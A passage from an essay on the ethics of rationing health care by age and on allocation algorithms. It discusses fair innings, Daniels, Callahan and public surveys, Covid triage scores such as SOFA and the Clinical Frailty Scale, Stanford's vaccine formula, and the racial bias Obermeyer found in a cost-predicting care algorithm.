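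Rivlin also observes that people who appeal to fair innings usually mention fairness only in connection with the length of a life. Wagland illustrates the difficulty with an old woman who has had a hard life and a man half her age who has already consumed far more resources. Fair innings would give the man priority, while giving everyone an equal share of resources over a complete life would put the woman first. Williams's version of fair innings takes account of her poor health but not her poverty. A health service that tried to take account of everything would have to judge how good each patient's life had been.

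### Planning care over a whole life

In *Justice between Age Groups*, Daniels (1983) argues that the young and the old should be seen as people at different stages of life rather than as rival groups, a view he developed in the book *Am I My Parents' Keeper?* (1988). Everyone who lives long enough passes through every age, so a rule that treats ages differently can still treat people alike over their whole lives. A lasting health insurance scheme works like savings, because people pay in when young and draw on it when old. It is reasonable to take from one stage of your own life to improve another, so Daniels concludes that care is fairly divided between ages if a prudent person planning a whole life would divide it that way.

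Daniels thinks such a person might choose an age limit. He compares a scheme that gives nobody over 70 expensive life-extending treatment, such as dialysis or heart bypass surgery, with one that ignores age and chooses patients by lottery. Suppose that, of every 100 people, 10 will need a life-saving machine before 70 and 40 will need one later, but there are only enough machines for 10. The age limit saves all 10 younger patients, while a lottery saves two of them on average and the other eight die before 70. Someone who did not know which of the 100 people she would be might therefore prefer the age limit. Daniels adds that any savings could pay for better support at home in old age.

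Daniels bases his non-utilitarian argument for rationing care by age on Rawls's complaint that utilitarians treat sacrifices between different people as if one person were making them within a single life. He argues that when care is rationed by age, the sacrifices really do fall within a single life. The same reasoning cannot defend rationing by race or sex, because people do not change race or, usually, sex during their lives.

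Daniels puts his planners behind a version of Rawls's veil of ignorance because real people, who know their own age, health and family, are poor judges of such a plan. He suggests the planners would protect a normal range of opportunities at every stage of life, which is a different aim from maximising years of life. This aim could also be a reason to object to existing treatment of older people. Daniels criticises the American system of the time for putting frail people into institutions too early, when they might have preferred help at home.

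The argument works only for arrangements that last. Daniels treats fairness between age groups and fairness between birth cohorts as separate questions, but Brauer (2008), in *Age rationing and prudential lifespan account in Norman Daniels' Just health*, argues that they are more closely connected than Daniels first thought. Fairness between cohorts means that people born in 1945 and 1985 should get roughly similar value for what they put in. For people who are already old, a new age limit has the same drawback as the DALY's age weights, and a software supplier that changed the limit every few years could impose that drawback on one cohort after another.

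In *Setting Limits* (1987), Daniel Callahan argued that a natural life span ends roughly in the late seventies or early eighties, by which time people have had the chance to do most of what a life offers. He held that society owes people help in reaching that age. Wagland quotes him as saying that beyond that age, medicine should only relieve suffering and no longer try to resist death. Callahan thought older people should accept this so that younger people can reach old age too.

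Taken literally, Callahan's rule would apply even when no younger patient was waiting, so scarcity alone can't justify it. The rule also requires agreement on when a life is complete, and people differ widely on that. Morreim (2014), who discusses Callahan's proposal, mentions that her father is healthy and active at 99. Wagland adds that Callahan sometimes says the old have had their fair share of resources, which is a different claim, because someone can reach 80 having hardly ever seen a doctor.

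In 2009 Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed the "complete lives system" in *The Lancet*. It combines several principles: giving priority to younger people, counting how long patients will live after treatment, saving more lives rather than fewer, and drawing lots between similar patients. In a public health emergency it also favours people whose work saves others. The proposal rejects QALYs. Utilitarians also count lives and years, but the proposal gives priority to younger people so that everyone has the chance of a complete life.

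It gives priority to people between about 15 and 40, ahead of infants as well as older people, on the grounds that adolescents have already received years of care and education and have begun to form plans, which an early death would waste. This fits badly with the case for equality, because if priority depends on how little life someone has had, a baby should come before a 20-year-old.

*Systemising triage* reports that Persad and his colleagues answer the charge of discrimination much as Daniels does, so their reply also works only if the age rule has been in place for a lifetime.

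### Objections from equal worth

Harris presented the fair innings argument even-handedly, but he also wrote what Wagland considers probably still the best argument against it. He argued that because nobody knows when they will die, the rest of each person's life is of indefinite length. Everyone who wants to go on living wants the same thing, the rest of their life, and they may want it equally strongly. It is equally wrong to frustrate that wish in each of them. A health service therefore should not prefer one person because she would probably live longer.

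Harris's premise that we don't know how long anyone will live is less secure than it was in 1985. A machine learning model may predict that one patient has about six months to live and another about 40 years. Neither figure is certain, but the two patients' futures are no longer equally indefinite. Harris also concedes that a reprieve of hours or days may not be worth having, which suggests that the value of a life to the person living it depends partly on how much of it is left. His argument is strongest where the patients' forecasts are similar, or too inaccurate to distinguish between them.

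Other critics think that comparing whole lives leaves out how people are faring now. Wagland discusses Dennis McKerlie's example of an old person who is very badly off and a younger person who is doing fairly well. McKerlie believes most people would help the old person first, even if the younger one would benefit more and even if the old person had already used more resources. The argument is persuasive about pain or isolation, but it is less decisive when both patients are dying, since neither is then much better off than the other.

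Geoffrey Cupit's objection, which Wagland also describes, is that people have an equal moral standing that should not change during their lives, and that a rule that treats them worse at 80 than at 40 fails to respect it. Juliana Bidadanure similarly argues that people of different ages should be able to stand before one another as equals. One of her examples of failing to do this is talking to old people as if they were babies. But she accepts some age limits when resources are scarce. Whether an age limit insults old people may depend partly on whether a hospital that withholds a ventilator from an 85-year-old still gives them attentive care.

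Jecker (2023), in *Dignity Across the Lifespan*, criticises the idea of the prudent planner. The planner has to reason as a competent adult, so she cannot be ignorant of every fact about her age. She knows, for example, that she is not an infant. She may also have absorbed her society's low opinion of the old. Jecker cites a finding that 80 per cent of Americans associate "young" with "good" more strongly than "old" with "good", and that this is just as true of elderly people. A planner with that bias could give too little to her own old age, even though she will be old herself. Jecker calls the tendency to treat middle age as the standard "midlife bias". In *Ending Midlife Bias*, Jecker (2020) argues that different values should be central at different stages of life.

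The association finding measures people's immediate reactions and does not show how they would plan after careful thought. The point about who does the planning is stronger. Jecker (2013), in *Justice Between Age Groups*, had already drawn on disability scholars' criticism of social contract theories. These theories tend to base justice on an agreement between capable reasoners, so they may neglect people who cannot take part, such as someone with advanced dementia.

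Jecker would replace the planner with a minimum that applies at every age. On this account, societies should make reasonable efforts to keep everyone above a threshold in ten capabilities, including health, bodily integrity, relationships and play. This rules out saving money by leaving old people in pain or without help to get out of bed. It does not settle who should get the last ventilator, because whoever goes without it will fall below the threshold. Jecker accepts that the account is not a complete theory of justice.

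A different objection is that older people contribute to others' lives. They care for grandchildren and spouses, and they have paid taxes for decades, partly to support the generation before them. A utilitarian has to count any such benefits that are still to come. But counting them could easily hurt older people, since a hospital that rewarded usefulness might put a working parent ahead of a retired widow. Savulescu and colleagues also warn that powerful people can abuse judgements of social worth, and would allow such judgements only for essential workers. The record of Seattle's dialysis committee, which favoured better-off patients in the 1960s, supports this concern. Past taxes are a better basis for the objection because they give older people a claim that does not depend on whether they are still useful. The size of that claim depends on what the scheme promised them.

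### What the public prefers

Researchers have asked the public to make these choices, often with a method called the person trade-off. Respondents say how many people from one group a programme would have to save to be as good as saving one person from another. In a Swedish study cited in *Age in the Time of COVID-19*, respondents were on average willing to sacrifice 35 people aged 70 to save one aged 30.

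The number of years at stake cannot explain that answer. If a 30-year-old has about 50 years left and a 70-year-old about 15, a utilitarian who counted years would treat saving one 30-year-old as equal to saving a little over three 70-year-olds. To reach a ratio of 35 with the equity weight above, r would have to be about 2.8, far more than the 0.33 that put the 40-year-old first. The respondents seem to have cared a great deal about how much life people had already had, or to have valued the old less for some other reason. *Value judgment of health interventions from different perspectives* reports that people's preferences in studies using hypothetical scenarios matched fair innings better than two rival principles based on how much health an illness takes away.

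People who discuss the question do not always agree. *Access to novel drugs and therapeutics for children and youth* describes citizens' panels whose members overwhelmingly wanted to put children before adults. They thought children had a right to as much time as everyone else, and they also valued what children might achieve. Participants in *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?* firmly rejected fair innings from the start and did not change their minds. They thought it was arbitrary and unfair, and said older people had just as much to give. They also rejected priority for people with life projects still to complete, because some people bloom late and many start new projects when they retire. The different settings may partly explain the disagreement, since the panels were comparing children with adults and discussing which drugs to fund, while the other group was discussing intensive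 care in a pandemic.

Savulescu and colleagues cite a survey on intensive-care beds for critically ill infants as evidence that the public supports utilitarian choices. Respondents preferred to save the infant with the better chance of survival, the longer expected life or the less severe disability. The survey shows that people care about how many years a patient will gain, but it cannot show what they think about age, because all the patients were infants.

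Specialists have mixed views too. In *Defining the ethical considerations surrounding kidney transplantation* (2022), Shrestha, Van Pilsum Rasmussen and colleagues surveyed 27 American clinicians who care for patients with kidney failure. The group considered it unacceptable to allocate kidneys solely by expected survival, and 72 per cent thought it appropriate to wait-list a patient who would probably die before the transplanted kidney failed. Yet 17 of the 21 who answered the second round rated age as important in assessing a patient.

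The largest study of this kind, the Moral Machine experiment, was about driverless cars rather than medicine. Edmond Awad and colleagues published it in *Nature* in 2018. Visitors to a website saw a car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should spare. The groups differed in features such as number, age, sex, fitness and social status, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each. Visitors from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million choices. Their three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

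The sample was large but not representative, because participants chose to take part and many were young men with a university education. The scenarios also left out how long anyone would live, so someone who spared a child may have been thinking of future years, fairness between lives, or neither. Choosing whom a car hits also differs from choosing whom a hospital treats, because nobody in the road has a claim to care based on medical need or decades of contributions.

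Even a perfect survey would leave the ethical question open, because someone would still have to judge whether the reasons behind a preference are good. Respondents in the Moral Machine also tended to spare people of high social status over homeless people, and few would want a hospital to copy that. The majority could be wrong about age too. Surveys can still help a health service learn which rules its public would find hard to accept, and they can expose a designer who assumes that everyone shares his values.

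### What each position would require of a system

These disagreements affect what a system has to calculate. The table applies the competing views to the three patients competing for one treatment place: A (aged 30, gaining 20 years), B (aged 78, gaining 6) and C (aged 45 and disabled, gaining 22). It uses 75 as a fair innings and 70 as Daniels's age limit.

| Position | What the system needs to know | How it chooses | Who gets the place |
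|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Length and quality of life with and without treatment | Most QALYs gained | A |
| Fair innings with a minimum span | Expected age at death without treatment | Anyone who would die short of the minimum goes first | A or C |
| Fair innings with weights (r = 1) | The same, plus years gained | Most weighted years: A 37.5, C 35.9, B 5.7 | A |
| Daniels | Age and medical need | Need, among people under the limit | C, if need means urgency |
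| Callahan | Age | No life-extending care after a natural life span | Not B, if the span ends before 78 |
| Complete lives | Age and expected survival | Priority peaks between 15 and 40 | Probably A |
| Harris's equal interest | Who wants to go on living | Draw lots | Anyone |

Jecker's minimum does not appear because it limits what a system may do to people rather than ranking them. The utilitarian entry depends on C's quality weight of 0.5. Savulescu and colleagues caution that a disabled person need not have lower well-being. If C's years count in full, C comes first instead.

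The positions also call for different kinds of system. A utilitarian system needs forecasts for each patient, which may come from a statistical score or a learned model. Callahan's limit is a fixed rule that requires only a date of birth. Harris's lottery needs no medical forecast beyond a check that treatment could help. Williams's version of the fair innings argument needs a history of each patient's health since birth, which few hospitals have. Deleting age from the records would make Callahan's limit impossible to apply but would have little effect on a utilitarian system.

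Better data would not settle the remaining choices. Medical records can improve the estimate of how long A and C will live, but they can't determine r. With the same forecasts, and each patient's years counted in full, C gets the place at r = 0, but A gets it if r is above about 0.7.

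## Triage by predicted survival in the Covid-19 pandemic

In early 2020, hospitals and governments feared they would run out of ventilators and intensive-care beds, and many adopted scoring rules meant to save the most lives. The rules usually aimed to maximize the number of patients who would leave hospital alive. This objective doesn't account for how long patients live afterwards, so a 30-year-old and a 78-year-old with the same chance of surviving the illness count equally.

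Most of these rules were paper scores and flowcharts rather than AI. They are relevant to AI because a model trained for the same job would probably have the same objective and learn from the same hospital records. *Machine learning-based derivation and external validation of a tool to predict death* describes a model of this kind for Covid patients, and gives the inaccuracy of the usual paper score as one reason for building it.

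### From organ failure and frailty to a place in the queue

That paper score was SOFA, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment. It gives 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems, using the oxygen level in the blood (lungs), blood pressure (circulation), creatinine (kidneys), bilirubin (liver), platelet count (clotting) and a test of consciousness (brain). The total runs from 0 to 24, and a higher total means worse organ failure. A European working group developed SOFA in 1994 for patients with sepsis. Sherak, Sajjadi and colleagues (2024) point out in *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* that its designers meant it to describe complications and warned that it was not for predicting outcomes. Yet 20 of the 26 American ventilator policies in one survey used it.

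An allocation rule then sorted the totals into tiers. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) compares three systems that many other states and hospitals copied.

| Priority | Pennsylvania | New York | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0–5 | 0–7 | 0–8 |
| Second | 6–8 | 8–11 | 9–11 |
| Third | 9–11 | 12 or more | 12–14 |
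| Fourth | 12 or more | – | 15 or more |

In a severe shortage, only patients in the first tier get treatment, so a patient with a score of 8 would get a ventilator under Maryland's system but not under the other two. The Pennsylvania and Maryland systems also lowered the priority of some patients with serious chronic illness.

British guidance used the Clinical Frailty Scale, which needs no blood tests. A clinician rates the patient from 1 (very fit) to 9 (terminally ill), mainly by how much help they need in daily life. People at 5 typically need help with tasks such as heavy housework, and people at 7 depend on others for personal care. DSRF UK, a Down's syndrome charity, objected that the scale also counts cognitive impairment and that most of the evidence for it comes from elderly people. A growing need for help is often a sign of failing health in an 80-year-old, but a 30-year-old with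 cerebral palsy may have needed the same help since childhood, for reasons that have little to do with whether she would survive intensive care.

### Three rules about age and disability

Italy's society of intensive-care doctors, SIAARTI, issued its recommendations on 6 March 2020, when hospitals in the north were filling up. *Clinical Ethics Recommendations for the Allocation of Intensive Care Treatments* (Vergano, Bertolini and colleagues, 2020) advised that hospitals might have to set an age limit for intensive care, but named no age. It recommended giving beds first to the patients most likely to survive, and then to those with the most years of life to save. The second criterion counts life-years, so it raises the arguments about giving older people less care. The society feared that without an agreed procedure, doctors would treat people in order of arrival and more patients would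 die.

In England, NICE's *COVID-19 rapid guideline* (2020) told hospitals to assess every adult for frailty on admission, "irrespective of age". Its flowchart classed patients as less frail if they had a frailty score below 5 and wanted critical care. A score of 5 or more led towards a branch where doctors might judge critical care inappropriate. Doctors had to consider the patient's wishes and other illnesses as well as the score.

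Disability groups feared that the Clinical Frailty Scale would carry too much weight in an overcrowded hospital. On 23 March 2020, the National Autistic Society emailed Paul Chrisp, who directed NICE's guidelines centre, about the use of the scale on "all adults". Two days later, NICE told doctors not to use it for younger people or for anyone with a stable long-term disability, a learning disability or autism, and to assess these patients individually instead. The revised flowchart, which the law firm Hempsons reproduced in *Coronavirus and Critical Care* (2020), reserved the scale for people over 65 without such disabilities.

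The amendment dealt with the disability groups' main complaint, but it also made age a factor again, which NICE had set out to avoid. A frail 66-year-old now got a score, while a 64-year-old who needed the same help did not. The rule scored only older patients because researchers had studied the scale mainly in that group.

Alabama's rule was much blunter. In a 2010 document, the state told hospitals, as a last resort, not to offer ventilators to people with severe intellectual disability, moderate to severe dementia or severe brain injury, according to the Alabama Political Reporter's *Feds resolve complaint over "discriminatory" Alabama emergency ventilator policy* (2020). The document also appeared to allow exclusion by age. The federal Office for Civil Rights reviewed the plan after two disability organisations complained. HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020),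 published on 8 April, reports that the state agreed to remove the document from its websites and to avoid similar disability exclusions and age cutoffs in future. The office closed the case without a finding of liability.

### Published rules and used rules

Alabama had already issued new guidelines in February 2020, but the old criteria were still online and it was unclear whether any of them still applied. HHS mentions no patient who lost a ventilator because of the old criteria. The case is therefore good evidence of what officials were willing to write down, but it doesn't show that anyone died as a result.

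The same caution applies to most of the American rules. In 2021 Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote that no hospital had yet needed to use its crisis standards, but the public health emergency lasted until 2023. Some hospitals in northern Italy ran short of beds and had to choose between patients, but it is hard to know how closely their doctors followed the society's advice. NICE's guideline took effect at once, whether or not beds were short, so doctors may have scored some disabled patients in the few days before NICE amended it.

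Researchers have tested the American rules on past patients' records. *Modeling outcomes using Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)* applied criteria adapted from New York's guidelines to 205 patients whom three New York City hospitals had put on ventilators in spring 2020. Hospitals following these criteria would have withheld or withdrawn ventilators from 117 of the patients. Of those 117, 28 survived, compared with 37 of the other 88.

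If the hospitals had followed the rule while they still had enough ventilators, they could have lost up to 28 lives and saved none. In a real shortage, the ventilators would have gone to other people. If those people had the same 42 per cent chance of survival as the 88, 117 ventilators would have saved about 49 of them instead of 28. So the rule might have saved more lives in total, even though it would have taken ventilators from more than two in five of the patients who survived.

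### How well SOFA predicted death

Whether such a rule saves lives depends on how well the score separates patients who will die from patients who will live. Researchers usually measure this by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple meaning. Pick at random one patient who died and one who survived. The AUC is the probability that the patient who died had the higher score, with ties counting as half:

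AUC = P(S_died > S_survived) + ½ P(S_died = S_survived).

Suppose two patients who died had scores of 9 and 6, and two who survived had scores of 7 and 4. Pairing each patient who died with each who survived gives four pairs. The patient who died has the higher score in every pair but one (6 against 7), so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a score that ranked every pair correctly would give 1.

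Raschke, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminant Accuracy of the SOFA Score for Determining the Probable Mortality*, calculated SOFA for 675 Covid patients in the southwestern United States, using the worst readings from the 48 hours before doctors put them on a ventilator. SOFA predicted death less accurately than age alone, with an AUC of 0.59 compared with 0.66. An AUC of 0.59 means that, given one patient who died and one who survived, SOFA would rank the pair correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A likely reason, given in ContagionLive's *SOFA Score Insufficient for Predicting COVID-19 Mortality Before Intubation*, is that most of these patients had badly failing lungs but little wrong with their other organs, so they got similar scores whether they lived or died.

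Not every study agrees. *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction* found that the score predicted death with an AUC of 0.883 among 320 Covid patients at Henry Ford Hospital. But only 111 of those patients needed a ventilator, and it is easier to predict who will die in a group that includes milder cases than among the patients a triage team must choose between, who all need one.

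The result may also be specific to Covid. Among 2,648 Covid patients in one Connecticut hospital system, Sherak and colleagues found an AUC of 0.795 for age and 0.679 for SOFA. Among 75,601 intensive-care patients from before the pandemic, SOFA did better than age, with an AUC of 0.735 against 0.628. Only a third of the Covid patients with SOFA scores of 6 or more died, although many guidelines used 6 as the point where survival became unlikely. A score that has worked well for years can fail on a new disease, and a learned model trained on records from before 2020 could have failed in the same way.

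### The cost of leaving age out

Many American states removed age from their rules during the pandemic or gave it less weight. Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, tested the effect of such changes on the records of 7,660 critically ill patients at 22 midwestern hospitals, none of which ran out of ventilators. They fitted their models at 12 hospitals and checked them at the other ten, where SOFA alone had an AUC of 0.54 and New York's tiers had 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. More than three-quarters of cases fell in New York's first tier, so a hospital would have needed some other way to choose among them.

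SOFA overestimated mortality among younger patients and underestimated it among the oldest. It implied that 13 per cent of patients under 40 would die, but 5 per cent did. For patients over 80, it implied 14 per cent, but 31 per cent died. A hospital that ranked people by SOFA alone would fail by the rule's own objective, because it would pass over some young patients who would probably have lived and give their ventilators to very old patients who were much more likely to die.

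Hermsen and colleagues propose a statistical score that includes age:

score = SOFA + 0.26 × (age − 18).

Each decade of age adds as much to the score as 2.6 SOFA points. Suppose Patient A is 30 with a SOFA of 14, and Patient B is 78 with a SOFA of 2. A scores 17.1 and B scores 17.6. The lower score goes first, so A has priority, despite organ failure severe enough for New York's lowest tier. Age gets such a large weight partly because SOFA predicted deaths so poorly in these patients. The weight would probably be smaller in the pre-pandemic patients, whose deaths SOFA predicted better than age did.

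States dropped age to protect older people from discrimination, but leaving it out may lead to more deaths, mostly among the young. Including it produces rankings close to those of a rule that favors the young, even though the objective counts every life equally. The proposed score also raised the AUC only to 0.62, so it would still rank 38 pairs in every 100 wrongly, and in some of those errors a fit older person would lose their place because of their age group's average. Govind Persad, who co-wrote the paper, also helped devise the complete lives system, but the argument here is about prediction and does not depend on the young having a stronger claim.

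The civil rights office opposed strict age cutoffs, but the Network for Public Health Law's *Legal Issues Underlying Key Decisions Regarding Scarce Resources* (2021) reports that the office's guidance let doctors consider age as one clinical factor in an individual assessment. Hermsen and colleagues suspect that states restricted the use of age further out of legal caution.

A machine-learning model might predict survival better than either score, but its designers would face the same choice about age. Hermsen and colleagues knew of no such model in use for rationing life support and doubted that health agencies would soon trust one.

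### The same score, different risks

The AUC measures only how well a score ranks patients. A score can rank patients equally well within two groups and still overstate the risk of death in one of them. Detecting this requires a check of calibration, which compares predicted deaths with actual deaths in each group.

Miller and colleagues made this comparison for 111,885 intensive-care stays at 118 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Black and white patients had the same median SOFA score, and similar shares of each group fell in Pennsylvania's first tier (67 and 68 per cent). Comparing only those shares would have missed the difference in mortality within the tier, where 2.7 per cent of Black patients died, compared with 3.8 per cent of white patients. Black patients therefore had to be healthier to get the same priority. To make the risks equal, Miller and colleagues had to raise the cutoffs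 for Black patients by two points. In a severe shortage under Pennsylvania's tiers, that change would have restored first priority in 2,601 of Black patients' stays, or 15.6 per cent.

Creatinine may be part of the explanation, because Black patients have higher levels on average than white patients whose kidneys work equally well. Black patients also have more chronic kidney disease, which raises the SOFA score much as sudden kidney failure does. NICE's first guideline had a similar fault, since it could count a stable condition as a sign that the patient was likely to die.

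Age also explains some of the gap, since the Black patients were about eight years younger on average, but a difference remained after Miller and colleagues adjusted for age, diagnosis and other illnesses. Adding age to the score did little to correct its overestimate of Black patients' mortality. At the ten hospitals where Hermsen and colleagues checked their score, adding age lowered the predicted mortality only from 13.6 to 13.4 per cent, while 12.0 per cent actually died.

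The evidence from Covid patients is less consistent. Sherak and colleagues found no significant difference in death rates between Black and white patients with scores of 3 or more. But *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19*, which used records from the same hospitals, found that Black patients were more likely to score 6 or above. If both findings are right, the score was reasonably fair as a forecast, but hospitals following a rule based on it would still have refused a larger share of Black patients, even with better calibration, because more of them arrived very ill.

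### Stanford's vaccine formula

The Californian vaccine formula that ITU describes was Stanford's. Unlike most of the ventilator rules, it was used to decide who got doses. In December 2020, Stanford Medicine had 5,000 doses for its first round. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that the list for that round included only seven of Stanford's more than 1,300 residents, who are qualified doctors still in training. Many residents were treating Covid patients, but the list included senior doctors who had worked from home since March.

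The formula was a fixed set of rules. Its "Vaccination Sequence Score" combined staff members' age with facts about their jobs and state health guidance (BigDATAwire, 2020). Talking Points Memo's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* reports a chief resident's explanation that residents lost out because they were young and had no assigned "location" to enter into the calculation. Residents rotate between departments, so the formula lacked a location for the people who moved around the hospital most.

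Age was a reasonable proxy for the risk of dying once infected, but it did not measure the risk of catching the disease at work, which was higher for residents than for colleagues at home. Here the narrow measure favoured older people and hurt younger ones. Missing location data also moved Stanford's residents down the queue. Researchers who calculate SOFA usually count a missing test as normal, which moves a patient up. Designers have to choose how to treat missing data, and either choice can put the wrong person first.

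Stanford's managers apologised after residents protested. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm* reports that the managers dropped the formula and gave more doses to front-line residents. Other hospitals had allocated doses without a formula. UCSF Medical Center in San Francisco asked a group of staff to study the guidelines and put the employees with the most patient contact, including janitors, first, according to Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*.

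## Learning need from records of past spending and treatment

Stanford's vaccine formula failed partly because it had no location data for residents. A learned model can misallocate care even when its data are complete and its predictions are accurate. It learns from records of what hospitals spent on patients and how patients did with the treatment they received. These records may be a poor measure of what the patients needed. If doctors gave a group too little care in the past, an accurate model will predict low spending or poor survival for that group. A hospital that allocates care by those predictions will give the group too little again.

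### An algorithm that predicted cost

Many American health systems offer patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are limited, so the health systems use software to choose patients. By industry estimates in 2019, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools, a learned model. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identified it as Impact Pro, which the health services company Optum sells.

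The records came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those who scored above the 55th.

Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern, so the gap did not depend only on how doctors had recorded diagnoses.

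To measure the gap's effect on who was selected, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection without it. They replaced white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation cannot show how many people became more ill because they missed a place.

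The cause was the target variable, which was each patient's total medical cost in the following year. Write R for the score, C for that cost and H for the number of chronic conditions. An unbiased score would meet both of these conditions, at least approximately:

E[C | R, Black] = E[C | R, white]

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white].

The model's scores reflected cost about equally well for Black and white patients, but not illness. In the top 5 per cent of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. They had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, though they used emergency departments and dialysis more. Possible reasons include poor transport, jobs that left no time for appointments, distrust of doctors, and discrimination by doctors. Because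 of this gap in spending, a model that predicted cost accurately had to understate how ill Black patients were, and better predictions of cost would not have helped.

There were sensible reasons to predict cost. The programme existed partly to save money, and patients who will soon need expensive care may well benefit from extra attention. Insurers also record cost for everyone, while no single number measures health. Obermeyer and colleagues tested the alternatives by training three new models that differed only in the variable they predicted. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each model scored highest.

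| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer who checked the three models' overall accuracy would have found them all reasonable, yet the choice among them nearly doubled the share of Black patients.

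Doctors made most of the final decisions, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2 per cent.

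### Since 2019

Optum repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and got the same result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the company, without pay, on a target variable that combined health with cost. Using this variable cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent, with the same inputs and training method.

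Optum was less accommodating in public. It called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, because hospitals were meant to combine the cost model with other information, especially the doctor's expertise. The hospital's enrolment figures suggest that this was a weak safeguard. New York's financial regulator and health commissioner told Optum's owner, UnitedHealth Group, to show that the software did not discriminate or stop using it. Government Technology reported that UnitedHealth replied that the model was "highly predictive of cost", which was true but did not address whether it discriminated. Obermeyer and colleagues hoped that a later version would include the improvements, but it remains unclear whether Optum released one.

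Researchers have since built checks for this fault. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* has users check whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) tests a method called AEquity, which compares possible target variables before anyone trains a full model. On data from the Obermeyer study, AEquity identified the least biased target with only 1,024 records.

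*RISED* (2026) proposes tests for hospitals to run before they adopt a model. The tests would compare the model's scores with a separate measure of clinical need. That measure must come from outside the model's own data, clinicians must find it credible, and developers must not derive it from what the model is trained to predict. These requirements are hard to meet. Even a count of chronic conditions depends on diagnosis, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out that people with poor access to care often go undiagnosed. A model trained on that count could still miss people who seldom see a doctor.

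Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited the original score again in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, using artificial records that Obermeyer and colleagues had generated from the real ones. They converted the score into a predicted number of chronic conditions and grouped patients by the features that best predicted illness. Across all patients, the average prediction was 1.35 conditions, close to the 1.36 observed. But the score understated illness by 0.78 conditions per patient in the sickest third and overstated it in everyone else. For the 3 per cent with kidney disease and the most earlier conditions, it predicted 4.3 conditions when they had 7.7. Those patients still ranked far above average, so the error may not have kept them from getting a place.

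Black patients were at a disadvantage in these data for two reasons. They were more likely to be in the sickest third, where the score understated everyone's illness, and within that third it understated theirs by 0.61 conditions more than white patients'. A model trained on chronic conditions had no detectable error in any of the groups, though a small overall racial gap remained. Modenesi and colleagues also trained a model on cost, and it overstated women's illness relative to men's by 0.73 conditions. A check for racial bias alone would have missed this. Because the records are artificial, the exact figures may not hold for real patients.

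Medicare, the American public insurance programme that mainly covers older people, still uses a formula that predicts spending to adjust what it pays private insurers for each member. If a group has had too little care, the formula predicts low spending and insurers get less money to look after its members. Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, tested two modified methods on the records of 4.4 million people. Both raised payments for racial and ethnic minorities without worsening the formula's overall fit to spending. The methods constrained or adjusted the results but kept spending as the target.

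### Why asthma looked protective

Survival is a better target than cost because patients care about it for its own sake. But records of who survived also reflect who got treatment.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American research project from the mid-1990s that built models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate model was a neural network, whose workings are hard to inspect. On one set of records it had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. But another program in the project, which produced readable rules, had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

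The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher than other patients'. A hospital that trusted the model could have sent them home without the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern and decided it was too risky to use on patients. They knew several ways to correct it for asthma, but they could not tell what else it had learned. They chose logistic regression instead, where anyone could see and change the weight on asthma. The case shows how a model could have harmed patients, though nobody was harmed.

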